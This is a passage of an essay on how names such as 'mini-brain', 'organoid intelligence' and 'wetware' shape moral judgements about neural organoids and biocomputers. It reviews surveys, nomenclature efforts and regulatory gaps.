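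The company launched its commercial product, the CL1, in 2025. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) reports that the CL1 has 59 electrodes, far fewer than the thousands in DishBrain, and that the first batch was 115 units. Customers can buy a unit or pay to use one remotely. People who have never worked in a cell-culture laboratory can now run experiments on human neurons, and some of them may read no account of the cells other than the one on the company's website.

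In August 2026 a rack of 20 units began operating at the National University of Singapore's medical school. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) says that each unit holds about 200,000 neurons and that a facility in Melbourne already runs 120 units. The Russian-language outlet RTVI points out that other reports give 800,000 neurons per unit, so the Singapore rack has either about 4 million neurons or about 16 million. The limits on neuron numbers that Milford and colleagues want would be hard to enforce when counts differ by a factor of four.

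Newer work may overcome DishBrain's inability to retain what it learned. According to Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü...*, a Turkish news report, researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln trained a CL1 system to play the racing game Mario Kart. In unpublished follow-up work, they found that the system could still play after training on other tasks. They used reservoir computing, in which the neurons turn incoming signals into complex patterns and only an outer layer is trained to interpret them. Much of what the system retains may therefore be stored in that layer rather than in the neurons.

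In November 2026 Cortical Labs unveiled HIVE, which links 15 of its computers so that separate groups of neurons can work on different parts of a problem. Edwards (2026) calls the system a "hive mind" in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, and the name HIVE suggests the same comparison. But dividing a problem among 15 cultures does not make them one mind, just as dividing work among 15 people in an office does not. To know whether HIVE differs morally from 15 separate machines, one would need to know how closely the cultures influence one another and whether any of them can feel anything.

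## How names for these systems affect moral judgement

Calling 15 linked cultures a hive mind may change what people think they owe the cultures, even though the name does not give them a mind. A name can have this effect before anyone has offered an argument, and can make the tissue seem to matter more or less than the evidence supports.

### How a word carries a conclusion

Most names put a thing into a class, and people already know how to treat things in that class. For example, a brain belongs, or once belonged, to somebody, while hospitals incinerate surplus tissue and owners may switch off their devices. So "the laboratory threw away forty mini-brains last month" suggests wrongdoing, while "the laboratory cleared out some old tissue" suggests routine cleaning. A more neutral version would be "the laboratory discarded forty cortical organoids, each six months old and about 2 millimetres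 wide", which gives facts that a moral duty might depend on without implying whether there is one.

Some words, such as "cruel" and "brave", both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call these thick concepts. Calling something "intelligent" describes what it can do and also gives it credit. Calling something "sentient", in the ordinary sense, attributes a capacity to it and implies that people could wrong it. The sentence "The organoid was intelligent enough to balance a pole" therefore describes a result and also credits the organoid. A neutral version would be "organoids met the standard for balancing a pole more often when an algorithm chose their corrections than when the corrections were random".

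A word can also change meaning partway through an argument. In "organoids are sentient, since they respond to stimulation, so laboratories should treat them like other sentient beings", the first "sentient" means responsive and the second means able to feel. Separating the two meanings gives "organoids respond to stimulation, and laboratories should protect them if they can also feel". Nobody has established that they can feel. The title of the Pong paper makes this confusion easy, although the argument does not appear in the paper.

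Sceptics can also shift between senses of a word. Nestor and Wilson define sentience as meaningful responses to stimuli, then describe the precautionary view as assuming that organoids have sentience "and, therefore, consciousness". That inference requires a stronger sense of "sentience" than the one they defined.

### "Mini-brain" and "brain in a dish"

Newspapers often use the term "mini-brain", and scientists have used it too. Madeline Lancaster, whose team introduced the unguided method, co-wrote a 2016 review called *Dishing out mini-brains*. The headline of the publisher's announcement of the Braille study included "mini brain organoids".

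Many researchers now find both "mini-brains" and "brains in a dish" annoying, according to Undark. Stanford Law School's *Are Neural Organoids Part of “Neurotechnology”?* (2026) says researchers still struggle to explain the field, and notes that a group of organoid researchers objected strongly to "mini-brain" in 2022. In *Minibrains*, Lopes, Kohman and colleagues call such names "ambiguous at best and deceptive at worst", because the names bring to mind independent beings that might run amok.

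"Mini" is probably the most misleading part of "mini-brain". A miniature poodle is a complete dog, so a reader may take a mini-brain to be a small but complete brain. "Brain in a vat" is worse because it implies a conscious subject: it comes from a thought experiment in which a computer feeds a disembodied brain all the experiences of an ordinary life. Lomax Boyd, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, told Undark that an organoid is "something much more modest and basic".

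Some of the scientists whom Lavazza and Chinaia interviewed opposed banning the term "mini-brain". They thought the risk of hype had to be weighed against the risk that people would not understand the research at all. "Neural organoid" does mean nothing to most people, but "a peppercorn-sized ball of brain cells" is just as easy to follow as "mini-brain" and doesn't suggest a complete brain.

Ravn and colleagues (2023), in *Public perceptions and expectations*, report on workshops with 51 members of the public in Italy, Greece and Denmark. Participants thought that names such as "mini-brains" might cause unnecessary concern, and that "cell cultures" sounded more neutral. That term sounds neutral partly because it doesn't mention neurons. It could equally describe a dish of skin cells, which few people think might be able to feel.

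### "Brain organoid" or "neural organoid"

Most surveys and ethics papers use "brain organoid". Some researchers prefer "neural organoid", because no organoid models a whole brain and some model the spinal cord. "Human brain organoid" can mean either a brain organoid made from human cells, which is accurate, or an organoid of the human brain, which suggests a size and complexity that no laboratory can produce.

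The broader term "neural organoid" covers both a ball of spinal cord tissue, which worries few people, and an organoid with both brainstem and cortex, which comes much closer to Birch's threshold. The region of the nervous system matters more morally than the choice between "brain" and "neural", so "cortical organoid" or "midbrain organoid" is better than either general term where it applies.

News coverage can exaggerate the name researchers give a system. Annie Kathuria's team called its fused tissue a "multi-region brain organoid", according to Undark, but Popular Science's headline called it a "whole-brain organoid", although tissue from every region does not make a whole brain.

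Pichl, Ranisch and colleagues (2023) have doubts even about the word "organoid" in *Ethical, legal and social aspects of human cerebral organoids and their governance*. They say it implies strong similarities to the real organ, in cell types and functions, that most models lack. They are right, but this is probably not a reason to give up the word. Any short name will leave something out, and researchers can say which similarities a particular organoid has.

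### "Organoid intelligence"

Smirnova and colleagues (2023), who set out the organoid intelligence programme, promised "intelligence-in-a-dish" in the title of their paper. Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times that Biological Black Box, a start-up in Baltimore, has gone further and claims to be building "a new computing life form". Sergiu Pasca told Zimmer that the publicity had gone far beyond the results, and that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous".

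Nestor and Wilson want the field to drop the term "organoid intelligence". They think it encourages reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. Once someone calls an organised pattern of neural firing "intelligence", people soon start asking how much intelligence the organoid contains. Nestor and Wilson also worry about neurorealism, a tendency to find a claim more believable when it comes with data from brains.

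Nestor and Wilson's practical concern is hasty regulation of organoids. They point to Chile, which wrote "neurorights" into its constitution after what they regard as exaggerated claims that brain-computer interfaces could read minds. The example shows that a loosely defined term can reach a constitution, but not that the resulting law was bad.

Supporters of the term "organoid intelligence" could reply that it describes a goal. Researchers adopted "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, when machines could do very little that deserved the name, and the field survived. This is a reasonable defence of the name of a research programme, but not of a claim such as "organoid intelligence can read Braille", which implies that the goal has already been reached.

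If Birch is right that intelligence does not make a being matter more, the term "organoid intelligence" is no reason to protect organoids, even if it is accurate. It would affect moral judgement only when readers assume that anything that thinks must also feel.

### "Wetware" and "biocomputer"

"Wetware" began as slang for the brain viewed as computer hardware. Companies now use the word for things they sell. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, calls its work with organoids wetware computing, and Cortical Labs has offered remote access to its cultures as "wetware as a service". Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, reports that some companies developing "biocomputers" let other researchers use them through the cloud.

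Both words classify the neurons as equipment. A customer can rent a computer, overload it and replace it without wronging it. "Wetware" also implies that there is software to run on it. If Seth is right that a brain has no division between software and hardware, the word misrepresents how neurons work, as well as making people more comfortable with treating them as equipment.

Nestor and Wilson object to the comparison with silicon on technical grounds, because living networks vary and do not scale predictably. The term "biocomputing" can also be applied broadly. Spichak uses it for linking organoids to a computer and recording how they react to electrical pulses or chemicals. On that description, testing an epilepsy drug on tissue in a multielectrode array counts as biocomputing, whether or not the tissue computes anything.

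### Names that play the tissue down

Most complaints about terminology concern names that exaggerate these systems' mental capacities. Names that play them down get less attention, perhaps because they sound like scientific caution. "Model", "platform" and "substrate" all describe how people use the tissue, which has no bearing on whether it could suffer. Organoids are models, but the word is reassuring because it suggests an imitation that lacks the original's capacities. Scientists also call laboratory mice models of human disease, and mice can feel pain. "Platform" presents the tissue as a product for customers to use, and "substrate" presents it as the material on which a computation runs.

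When surgeons operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic, some doctors explained the babies' reactions as reflexes. Some of the movements probably were reflexes, but the word made it easier not to ask whether others were signs of pain.

A calmer name is sometimes better. The Scientist's *Loaded Words* recalls that doctors changed "nuclear magnetic resonance" to "magnetic resonance imaging" because "nuclear" frightened patients, although the scan exposes nobody to radiation. Everyone could check that the frightening implication was false. With neural tissue, it is disputed whether the disturbing implication is false, at least for the more complex assembloids, so it would be premature to choose a name just because it disturbs nobody.

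Lavazza and Chinaia call exaggerated fear about organoid research "moral hype", and warn that efforts to calm it can lead people to underestimate real problems. *The End of Personification*, for example, rightly warns against attributing to a few cells what belongs to a whole person, but it also states that scientists agree organoids will probably never show signs of consciousness. Scientists may agree less than this suggests, since Inarimori and colleagues note that the 184 researchers surveyed in China had diverse views on consciousness.

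### The "pre-embryo"

Scientists had a similar dispute about human embryos in the 1980s. The American biologist Clifford Grobstein used "preembryo" for roughly the first two weeks after fertilisation. Mary Warnock's committee used "embryo" when it recommended the 14-day limit in 1984. Anne McLaren, a biologist on the committee, adopted "pre-embryo" as opposition to embryo research grew in Parliament, as did the voluntary body that supervised British fertility clinics.

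The term "pre-embryo" marked a real biological difference. In the first two weeks, most of the cells are developing into the placenta and membranes, and the cluster of cells can still split into twins. Biologists can identify the cells that will form the body only when a line called the primitive streak appears, at around day 15.

The term "pre-embryo" also came into use at a convenient time. David Davies, another member of Warnock's committee, complained in *Nature* in 1986 that people who introduced the term were manipulating words to polarise an ethical discussion. Lee Silver, a Princeton biologist who was sympathetic to reproductive technology, later wrote that fertility doctors had embraced it for political rather than scientific reasons.

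Even if the accounts of the biology and the politics are both accurate, the term "pre-embryo" makes a change in cell arrangement look like a change in moral status. Neither the term nor the 14-day rule gives someone who values an embryo for what it could become a reason to change their view. To persuade that person, McLaren would have needed an argument about potential.

In the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, Parliament used the term "embryo" rather than "pre-embryo" and allowed research on embryos for up to 14 days. "Pre-embryo" may have reduced opposition to embryo research during the debate, but supporters did not need the term in the law.

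In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over seven frozen embryos. The trial judge rejected any distinction between a preembryo and an embryo, regarded the embryos as children and awarded custody to the wife. In 1992 the state's Supreme Court adopted the term "preembryo", held that the preembryos were neither persons nor property, and decided in the husband's favour. It observed that such distinctions matter because language defines legal status. The word alone did not settle the case, since the court had other grounds for its decision, but both courts treated the choice of word as important.

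### The "synthetic embryo"

In the later dispute, the alarming name came from scientists themselves. In 2022 two groups, led by Jacob Hanna and Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, grew structures from mouse stem cells that resembled embryos with a beating heart and the beginnings of a brain. Both groups put "synthetic embryos" in the titles of their papers, but the final version of Zernicka-Goetz's paper, in *Nature*, had "embryo model" in its title.

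In June 2023, headlines described human embryo models made from stem cells as "synthetic human embryos". The International Society for Stem Cell Research replied that the models were neither synthetic nor embryos. They consist of ordinary living cells, and the society said they could not and would not develop to the equivalent of a human after birth.

"Synthetic" was a poor choice because it suggests something made from chemicals. The case for saying "model" instead of "embryo" is less complete, because it relies on a prediction about how far these structures can develop. Testing that prediction would require transferring a human embryo model into a womb, which the society's own guidelines sensibly forbid.

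In 2021 researchers at Monash University reported structures made from reprogrammed skin cells that resembled an embryo a few days old, and called them "iBlastoids". Despite the modest name, Australia's licensing committee decided that they met the legal definition of a human embryo and regulated them accordingly. Neural organoids are also best judged against a definition, whatever their makers call them.

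### What surveys and experiments have measured

People who object to "mini-brain" assume that the term changes how readers judge the tissue. This is plausible, but it has not been measured for organoids. None of the 13 attitude studies that Inarimori and colleagues review appears to have given people different names for the same organoid.

Two of the studies varied the description. In *Translational Bioethical Decision-Making*, Evans (2024) surveyed 2,095 people in the US and described organoids as having either no consciousness or the consciousness of an insect, a pig or a human fetus. The description did not affect how respondents thought people should treat the organoid.

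The other was an experiment with 357 people, mostly in Britain and the United States. They imagined future organoids that could feel pain, see brightness, do both or do neither, and rated on a seven-point scale how permissible it was to create, use, damage or destroy them. Both abilities lowered the ratings slightly. Pain accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained, and vision for a little over 1%. The average rating for creating the organoids was between 4.6 and 5.5 in every group.

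It is unclear why Evans found no effect and the experiment found a small one. "The consciousness of a pig" may be harder to imagine than pain. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of the experiment's participants for failing comprehension checks, so its result describes fairly careful readers. If an explicit statement about pain has only a small effect on such readers, a name alone might affect them even less, though it might have more effect on someone who reads only the headline.

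The wording of a survey's introduction may also affect people's answers. Evans ended the description by mentioning treatments for diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's, and 70% of respondents agreed that the research should continue, while 9% disagreed. *U.S. Public Attitudes About Human Brain Organoids* (Cate, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,030 US adults in September 2025. Its introduction also mentioned medical benefits, but added that scientists had put organoids into animals and were trying to link them to computers. Support was about 59%, and opposition 21%. The surveys' questions and dates also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the introductions. Evans thinks support would have been much lower without any mention of disease.

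In the survey by Cate and colleagues, 43% agreed that using human brain organoids would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, and 40% agreed that it would make it too difficult to say what is human. The words "human brain" may have encouraged such answers, but neither survey can show whether they did, because both used the same name throughout.

A name like "human mini-brain" may also lead some members of the public to ask whose brain it is before they ask what it feels. Ethicists tend to overlook the first question. In *The Public's Ethical Issues with Brain Organoid Research and Application* (Evans, 2022), 41% of respondents regarded an organoid as an extension of the person who donated the cells, and 38% agreed that if an organoid could think, it might have the donor's thoughts. *Japanese attitudes toward human brain organoid research* likewise found people who believed that organoids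 inherit a donor's psychological traits and who overestimated how achievable organoid consciousness is.

Evans suggests that scientists could gain a little trust by speaking of organoids as respected entities rather than objects. Respect for what donated cells mean to a donor is a good reason to speak carefully. But "respected entity" could also lead readers to think that the organoid itself has a claim to respect.

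Researchers have tested the effect of names more directly elsewhere. In 2015 the psychologists Małgorzata Mikołajczak and Michał Bilewicz reported that people attributed more humanness to the unborn when a text said "child" instead of "foetus", and that attributing more humanness was associated with less support for abortion. In a 2011 study by Boyka Bratanova and colleagues, people who learned that an unfamiliar animal, a tree kangaroo, was food thought it less capable of suffering and less deserving of moral concern. This result is perhaps the most relevant to "wetware", because classifying the animal by its use changed what people believed it could feel.

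In 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues ran two experiments on names for AI, with 397 and 622 people. Terms such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" affected how complex a system seemed and how much people trusted it, but the experiments did not measure concern for the system. In 2024, Ali Ladak and colleagues measured that concern by asking 1,163 people how wrong it would be to harm various AIs. They varied the AIs' features rather than their names, and found that a humanlike body and signs of concern for others had the largest effects.

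In *The Terminology of Artificial Sentience*, Pauketat (2021) favours the term "artificial sentience", partly because it draws attention to artificial beings that would deserve moral consideration. The Sentience Institute, where Pauketat worked, nevertheless asked the public about "robots/AIs". That was sensible, because survey answers are unclear when respondents understand a term differently from one another.

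An experiment on names for organoids would be easy to run. Participants would all read the same description, with the tissue randomly called a "mini-brain", "neural organoid" or "biocomputer", and then say what it could feel and how people should treat it. Some participants should see only a headline. If Cate and colleagues had split their sample evenly between two names, they would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points in support. Britain might be a good place to start, because the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural Organoids* notes that nobody there has yet done public engagement work on the subject, and recommends it.

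## Attempts to agree on a vocabulary

In 2022, a group of 19 organoid researchers agreed on names for organoid tissue, based on how laboratories make it and which part of the nervous system it resembles. In 2024, a different group of 17 called for shared definitions of words for capacities, such as "learning" and "consciousness", that would apply to both living tissue and silicon. Defining capacities is much harder than naming tissue, because researchers can check an organoid for spinal cord cells but cannot yet check whether it is conscious.

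### Names for the tissue

*A nomenclature consensus for nervous system organoids and assembloids* (Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues, 2022) defines an organoid as laboratory-grown tissue that organises itself, contains several types of cell and has some of the structure and function of an organ. A ball of mature neurons that barely rearrange themselves after being packed together is not an organoid by this definition.

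A tissue's name should imply no more than the evidence supports. The default is "neural organoid". Researchers should use a narrower name, such as "hindbrain organoid", only if they have strong evidence that the tissue reproduces the named region, usually from comparing it with human tissue.

| Tissue | Name under the 2022 rules |
|---|---|
| Tissue that nobody steered towards a particular region | Unguided neural organoid |
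| Tissue steered towards the cortex, with evidence that it resembles cortex | Cortical organoid, a type of regionalized neural organoid |
| Stanford's chain of sensory, spinal, thalamic and cortical parts | Multi-region assembloid |
| An organoid combined with immune cells | Multi-lineage assembloid |
| Joined organoids from two different donors | Inter-individual assembloid |
| A human organoid transplanted into a rat | Grafted organoid |

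Under these rules, the fused tissue from Johns Hopkins is an assembloid. All 19 researchers felt strongly that nobody should call a neural organoid a "whole-brain organoid" or a "mini-brain", though one of them, Madeline Lancaster, had once used "mini-brains" in a title.

Pașca and colleagues also advise researchers to describe what cells do rather than use "sentience", "intelligence", "learning" or "pain" to suggest that an organoid has a mind. For example, cells in a retinal organoid respond to light, but researchers should not say that the organoid can see. For the Stanford assembloid, following this advice would mean reporting that capsaicin set off waves of activity, without saying that it hurt. The advice appeared a few weeks before the Pong paper, which said that neurons "exhibit sentience".

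Other researchers have adopted the rules unevenly. The review *The utility of animal models in hiPSC-based studies of autism spectrum disorder* adopts them explicitly. The review *Human Brain Organoids* uses the categories of assembloid but keeps "brain organoids" in its title. *Recreating the human brain* gives its own definition of an assembloid.

The naming rules distinguish types of tissue well, but they leave out much of what might matter morally. "Cortical organoid" is the correct name whether the tissue is two months or five years old, and whether it is left undisturbed or used to balance a virtual pole. Anyone concerned about whether an organoid can feel would want its age and connections stated as well.

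The rules are also partly meant to reassure. Pașca and colleagues reject "humanized animals" because it raises concerns that transplants might give animals advanced mental abilities, and they warn that emotive terms could damage scientific progress. "Grafted organoid" fairly describes the surgery but not any effect on the animal's mind, so people with that concern still need to see tests of the animal.

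### The 2024 call

Brett Kagan's dispute with critics of the Pong paper led to a more ambitious proposal. *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that words can have normative implications, especially when people are unsure what they are describing and whether it deserves moral concern. Calling an organoid clever might affect how people treat it, because most people know little else about it, whereas calling a hammer clever has no such effect because everyone knows what a hammer is.

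The call covers both tissue and silicon because researchers in both fields use the same words differently. In 2007, Legg and Hutter identified at least 71 definitions of "intelligence". Kagan and colleagues suggested in their 2023 reply to critics that papers include glossaries, but the 2024 group thinks this would burden readers, especially non-experts, and would prefer a single guide that everyone can cite.

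Under one proposal, authors would flag each contested word as "empirical" or "nominally qualitative". An empirical term, such as "learning", refers to something researchers can measure, in this case through changes in behaviour. A nominally qualitative term represents a subjective perspective, as with "phenomenal consciousness", for which nobody has a robust measure. Some words can be used either way, so authors would have to say which sense they mean.

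"Learning" is less straightforward than this suggests. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026, in *Embodied Neurocomputation*) tried about 1,300 ways of setting up the signals between computer and neurons in the navigation study by Cortical Labs and Honda, and found 12 that consistently produced learning. If a culture that learned nothing had a 1 in 100 chance of passing the test, about 13 of the 1,300 would pass by luck. Zhou and colleagues looked for learning across several episodes, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but other laboratories may set a lower bar. A shared definition would need to set how much improvement counts and how long it must last, since the pole-balancing organoids lost their improvement within 45 minutes.

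The other category's label, "nominally qualitative", could easily mislead readers into thinking that the question of whether an organoid is conscious has no answer. An experience is subjective in the sense that somebody has it, but whether an organoid is in pain does not depend on what anyone thinks. Kagan and colleagues recognise that consciousness might become measurable one day, so the label describes the state of the available tests.

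The procedure for agreeing on definitions is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then reconsider their own:

1. Language models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, analyse existing definitions and produce a starting point.
2. Participants answer fairly open questions about a list of chosen terms.
3. The organisers sort overlapping answers into categories.
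4. Participants comment on the results, and the organisers repeat the sorting and consultation until there is enough agreement.
5. If a term still divides people, a weighted majority vote decides it.

Kagan and colleagues do not say how much agreement would be enough or whose votes would count for more. As of late 2026, they do not appear to have published any agreed definitions, or even the results of a first round. Cortical Labs was still linking to the terminology survey more than two years after the call.

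### How similar exercises have gone

A Delphi panel can work quickly, even on a subject close to this one. Researchers had 25 names for the condition of patients who seem unresponsive but can follow instructions through brain activity alone. For *Consensus on covert awareness* (2025), Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues recruited 96 experts, 75 of whom completed two rounds in about two months. The experts rated statements from 1 to 5, and a statement passed only if at least 75% gave it a 4 or 5, the median was 5 and the ratings did not vary much. Five of the 16 statements about definitions passed in the first round, and the total rose to 11 after the organisers rewrote the rest in response to comments. The panel chose the name "covert awareness", with 87% in favour.

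This success is only partly encouraging for the 2024 call. The definition that passed refers to patients who may be able to follow commands or communicate by changing their own brain activity, which doctors can test. Support for a rival definition fell from 72% in the first round to 63% after the organisers replaced a hidden "cognitive capacity" with a hidden "consciousness" that scans or electrical recordings could reveal. They had changed more than one word, and some experts had dropped out, so the mention of consciousness may not be why support fell. Still, the panel found it easier to agree on what patients could do.

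Another way to reach agreement is to remove the difficult words. *Toward an operational definition of Artificial Intelligence for health care informatics* describes a Delphi survey in which participants recommended dropping "perceiving", "deciding" and "reasoning" from a definition of AI. The final definition leaves these words out, although only about half of the 63 second-round participants wanted to remove such humanlike terms. This approach may be fine for hospital software, but it would not help with organoids, since those are the words people are arguing about.

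Kagan and colleagues hope that drafts from language models will be free of any single person's bias. They probably will be, but they can also describe agreement that doesn't exist. Michael Levin, one of the 17, was involved in a similar exercise on the definition of life. In the supplementary material to *What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o sorted scientists' definitions into groups and wrote a "consensus" for each. The consensus for one group of 15 scientists, including Mark Solms, states that living things actively resist entropy (roughly, disorder) and maintain a boundary. By the model's own count, only three of the 15 definitions mentioned opposing entropy, and only four mentioned boundaries.

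The groups also differed between analyses. GPT-4o put Chris Adami and Rita Pizzi in different groups, while another analysis by Bender and colleagues put them in the same one. Participants in the terminology project would need to see the original definitions alongside any summary, or they might refine a position that few people hold.

### "Sentience" under the scheme

The 2024 call uses learning and consciousness as its examples, but "sentience" is a better test because it has so many meanings. In *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, Dodig-Crnkovic (2026) proposes another, by which all living organisms are sentient to some degree. A bacterium counts as sentient because it moves towards food and away from toxins, though she does not think it has conscious experience.

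| Meaning of "sentient" | Kind of usage | Does a culture that learned Pong qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes (the Pong paper) | Empirical | Yes |
| Responding differently to what is good and bad for it (Dodig-Crnkovic) | Mostly empirical | Unclear: a missed ball may not be bad for the cells, and a culture may not be an organism |
| Having any subjective experience (Rouleau and Levin) | Nominally qualitative | Unknown |
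| Able to have experiences that feel good or bad (Birch) | Nominally qualitative | Unknown |

The flags would settle one part of the dispute. If the Pong paper had marked "sentience" as empirical wherever it appeared, including in the title, scientists could not reasonably have accused it of claiming that the neurons felt something, though they could still have called the word a poor choice. The flags would also expose any argument that moves from a culture's response to pulses to a duty to protect it.

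But these flags would not show whether the culture feels anything, or whether its responses are even weak evidence that it does. Readers would also not know which meaning to assume when an author forgets the flag. And "sentient (empirical)" might sound stronger than "sentient", as if someone had detected the capacity that Birch is worried about.

News reports would seldom keep flags such as "(empirical)". *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) has no flag after "outsmart" in its title, and it reported that the linked neurons in HIVE were working "better and smarter".

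### Can a definition avoid taking sides?

Kagan and colleagues want "theory-agnostic" definitions, which people could accept whatever theory they hold. This is possible for some subjects. *Alternatives to Realist Consensus in Bio-Ontologies*, by Sterner, Witteveen and Franz, describes a shared vocabulary for the anatomy of the insect group that includes bees, wasps and ants. Its designers define body parts by structure and position because theories about which parts share an evolutionary origin keep changing. Entomologists can therefore agree on where a part is while disagreeing about its ancestry. The 2022 organoid names are neutral in much the same way.

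Defining sentience as having "experiences that feel good or bad" is fairly neutral. People who think feeling depends on the midbrain can accept it, and so can people who think it depends on a global workspace. But a laboratory can't test for sentience with this definition alone. Someone would have to add a measurable sign, such as a working midbrain or a broadcast of information, and people who reject the theory behind that sign would reject the definition.

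Dodig-Crnkovic's definition applies only to organisms, so a computer could not be sentient however it worked, which many functionalists deny. This restriction is not a fault in her paper, because she presents the definition as part of a theory of living things, but it makes the definition a bad choice for a guide meant to cover both tissue and silicon.

An attempt to agree on a vocabulary can produce a neutral definition of sentience or a testable one, but at present probably not both. The neutral definition seems more useful because it at least lets people disagree about the same thing and argue separately about which tests are good.

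### Should a vote decide?

In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. The vote changed how Pluto was classified but nothing about Pluto itself. A profession sometimes needs to choose how to use a word, and voting on it is harmless if everyone understands that this is all they are choosing.

A vote on "sentience" could do more damage. If the majority defined it as "responsive to sensory impressions", a review board might stop treating sentience as a reason to protect anything, even though nobody had learned anything new about what can feel.

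The weights given to votes could also decide the outcome. Suppose 40 engineers and 60 ethicists and psychologists vote, and 30 of the engineers and 15 of the others prefer the responsive meaning. It loses with 45 of 100 votes. If engineers' votes count double because they use the term most, it wins with 75 of 140. Both groups would have to accept the weights before they knew the result.

Who takes part also matters. Anyone can register an interest, but people who think that organoids have nothing to do with intelligence may not want to join a project on "diverse intelligent systems". Kagan and colleagues describe organoids as a step towards such systems, which is a weaker claim than calling them intelligent already. A sceptic might still feel that using this title prejudges whether organoids are intelligent.

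Standard vocabularies can be developed without settling every dispute. Sterner and colleagues quote a rule from the OBO Foundry, which coordinates standard vocabularies for biology and medicine. As of 2018, the rule defined scientific consensus as several independent laboratories reaching the same conclusion within a year, with less than 10% of published opinion dissenting. "Sentience" would plainly fail that test. Without a consensus, a vocabulary's maintainer could leave the term out, or choose a view for practical reasons and note the controversy. A committee on the names of large-scale brain networks has a similar policy. According to *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature*, its task includes reporting open questions and continuing debates as well as points of agreement.

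### The company's interest

Two of the 17 authors, Kagan and Michael Mahlis, declare that they are employees of Cortical Labs, and Kagan declares that he is also a shareholder. The others declare no competing interests. People who want to take part register on the company's website.

Cortical Labs advertises its product as "an intelligence that learns intuitively", so it benefits if cultures can easily qualify as learning and intelligent. It could lose a great deal if people came to believe that the cultures suffer. The proposed division happens to serve both interests, because it treats "learning" as a measurable fact and consciousness as something that cannot be measured.

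That doesn't make the division wrong. Consciousness is harder to measure than learning, as many people with no shares in the company say. It would also be unfair to treat the other 15 as if they worked for Cortical Labs. Organoid researchers have interests too. Pașca and colleagues declared no competing interests, but their work depends on public support, which they say they want to protect.

The company's interest is a good reason for someone outside it to run the survey. The organisers should also publish the threshold for agreement and the voting weights before anyone answers, and release the anonymous answers afterwards. In the study of covert awareness, the people who wrote the questions did not answer them, and that precaution would be easy to copy.

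### Agreeing without a shared definition

Biologists have long managed without agreeing on what many taxonomic names mean. In *Coordinating dissent as an alternative to consensus classification*, Sterner, Witteveen and Franz (2020) cite an analysis of 151 classifications of birds published between 1886 and 2014. It found 19,260 combinations of a species name and a meaning, of which only 11 were used consistently by all the authorities.

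Taxonomists can disagree about which organisms belong to a species and still know they are discussing the same species. The naming rules tie each species name to a preserved specimen, called the type, but leave open which other organisms the name covers. Careful authors also say whose account of the species they are following, so experts can record whether one author's group matches, contains, overlaps with or excludes another's.

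For "sentience", a person with toothache could similarly serve as the type, so that the word would refer to whatever capacity makes the toothache unpleasant. Authors who meant something else would say whose meaning they were using. A shared list could then record how the meanings are related. For example, everything that can feel pleasure or pain presumably responds to sensory impressions, but many things that respond may feel nothing. A reader who looked up the Pong paper's meaning would see that the experiment had not shown that the cultured neurons could feel anything.

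The comparison with species fails when someone has to classify an organoid. Sterner and colleagues recommend their approach where people disagree about what terms mean but largely agree about how to apply them. A botanist can compare a new plant's leaves with those of the type specimen, but nobody knows which features of a person with toothache to look for in an organoid. The method could therefore keep the discussion clear, but a laboratory could not use it to determine whether its tissue was sentient.

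Prahl and Li (2025), in *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, collected 60 definitions of terms for systems that combine people or other living things with machines. Two people separately scored each definition on who is in control, how closely the parts are connected and how favourable the wording is. They agreed about 87% to 92% of the time, depending on the question. Most of the definitions were favourable in tone, which is worth knowing before adopting one. Prahl and Li don't choose among the definitions, but recommend that researchers say which meaning they intend.

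Useful questions about a definition of sentience would be whether it requires experience, whether it requires life and whether anyone can test it. A list of this kind would address Kagan's complaint about glossaries, because readers could learn the main meanings once instead of starting again with every paper. Someone would have to maintain the list, but it would not require a vote. Individual papers would still need short glossaries for unusual terms.

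Titles and press releases have no room to define terms, so the advice of Pașca and colleagues to describe what the cells did is hard to improve on there. For example, "Cultured neurons improved at Pong when misses brought unpredictable pulses" is a little long for a title, but readers can understand it without a definition of sentience.

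## How such tissue is treated while its status is unknown

In the United States, Britain and Germany, the legal rules for neural tissue depend mainly on where its cells came from and whether it is put into an animal, and hardly at all on whether the tissue might feel anything.

If someone in England gives a skin sample for research, the Human Tissue Act 2004 requires their consent to its storage and use because it is human tissue. A laboratory may then reprogram some of the skin cells into stem cells and grow organoids from them. The Act excludes material created outside the body, so the organoids are legally cell cultures, whatever their age. If a researcher puts one into a mouse, a much stricter law applies because the organoid is now part of a living vertebrate.

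The Nuffield Council's *Neural Organoids* traces this gap to the Act's history. Parliament passed the Act in 2004 after scandals in which hospitals had kept organs without proper consent, and lawmakers had no reason then to consider brain tissue grown in a dish.

### What triggers review

Laboratories in many countries follow the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which are not law. Pichl and colleagues report that the society puts organoid research in category 1A, which is exempt from specialised review. In the 2025 edition of the guidelines, the society reports no evidence so far of "issues of concern" such as consciousness or pain, but asks researchers to be aware of problems that may arise as organoids mature for longer or are joined together. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify when a researcher should stop and consult someone.

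The society is stricter about research involving animals. *Human brain organoid code of conduct* (Hoppe, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that the society advises oversight when researchers put human stem cells into primates or animal embryos, with particular attention to how far the cells integrate.

| | Organoid in a dish | What triggers review | After transplantation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell society | Exempt from specialised review | Nothing about the organoid itself | Oversight, especially for primates and animal embryos |
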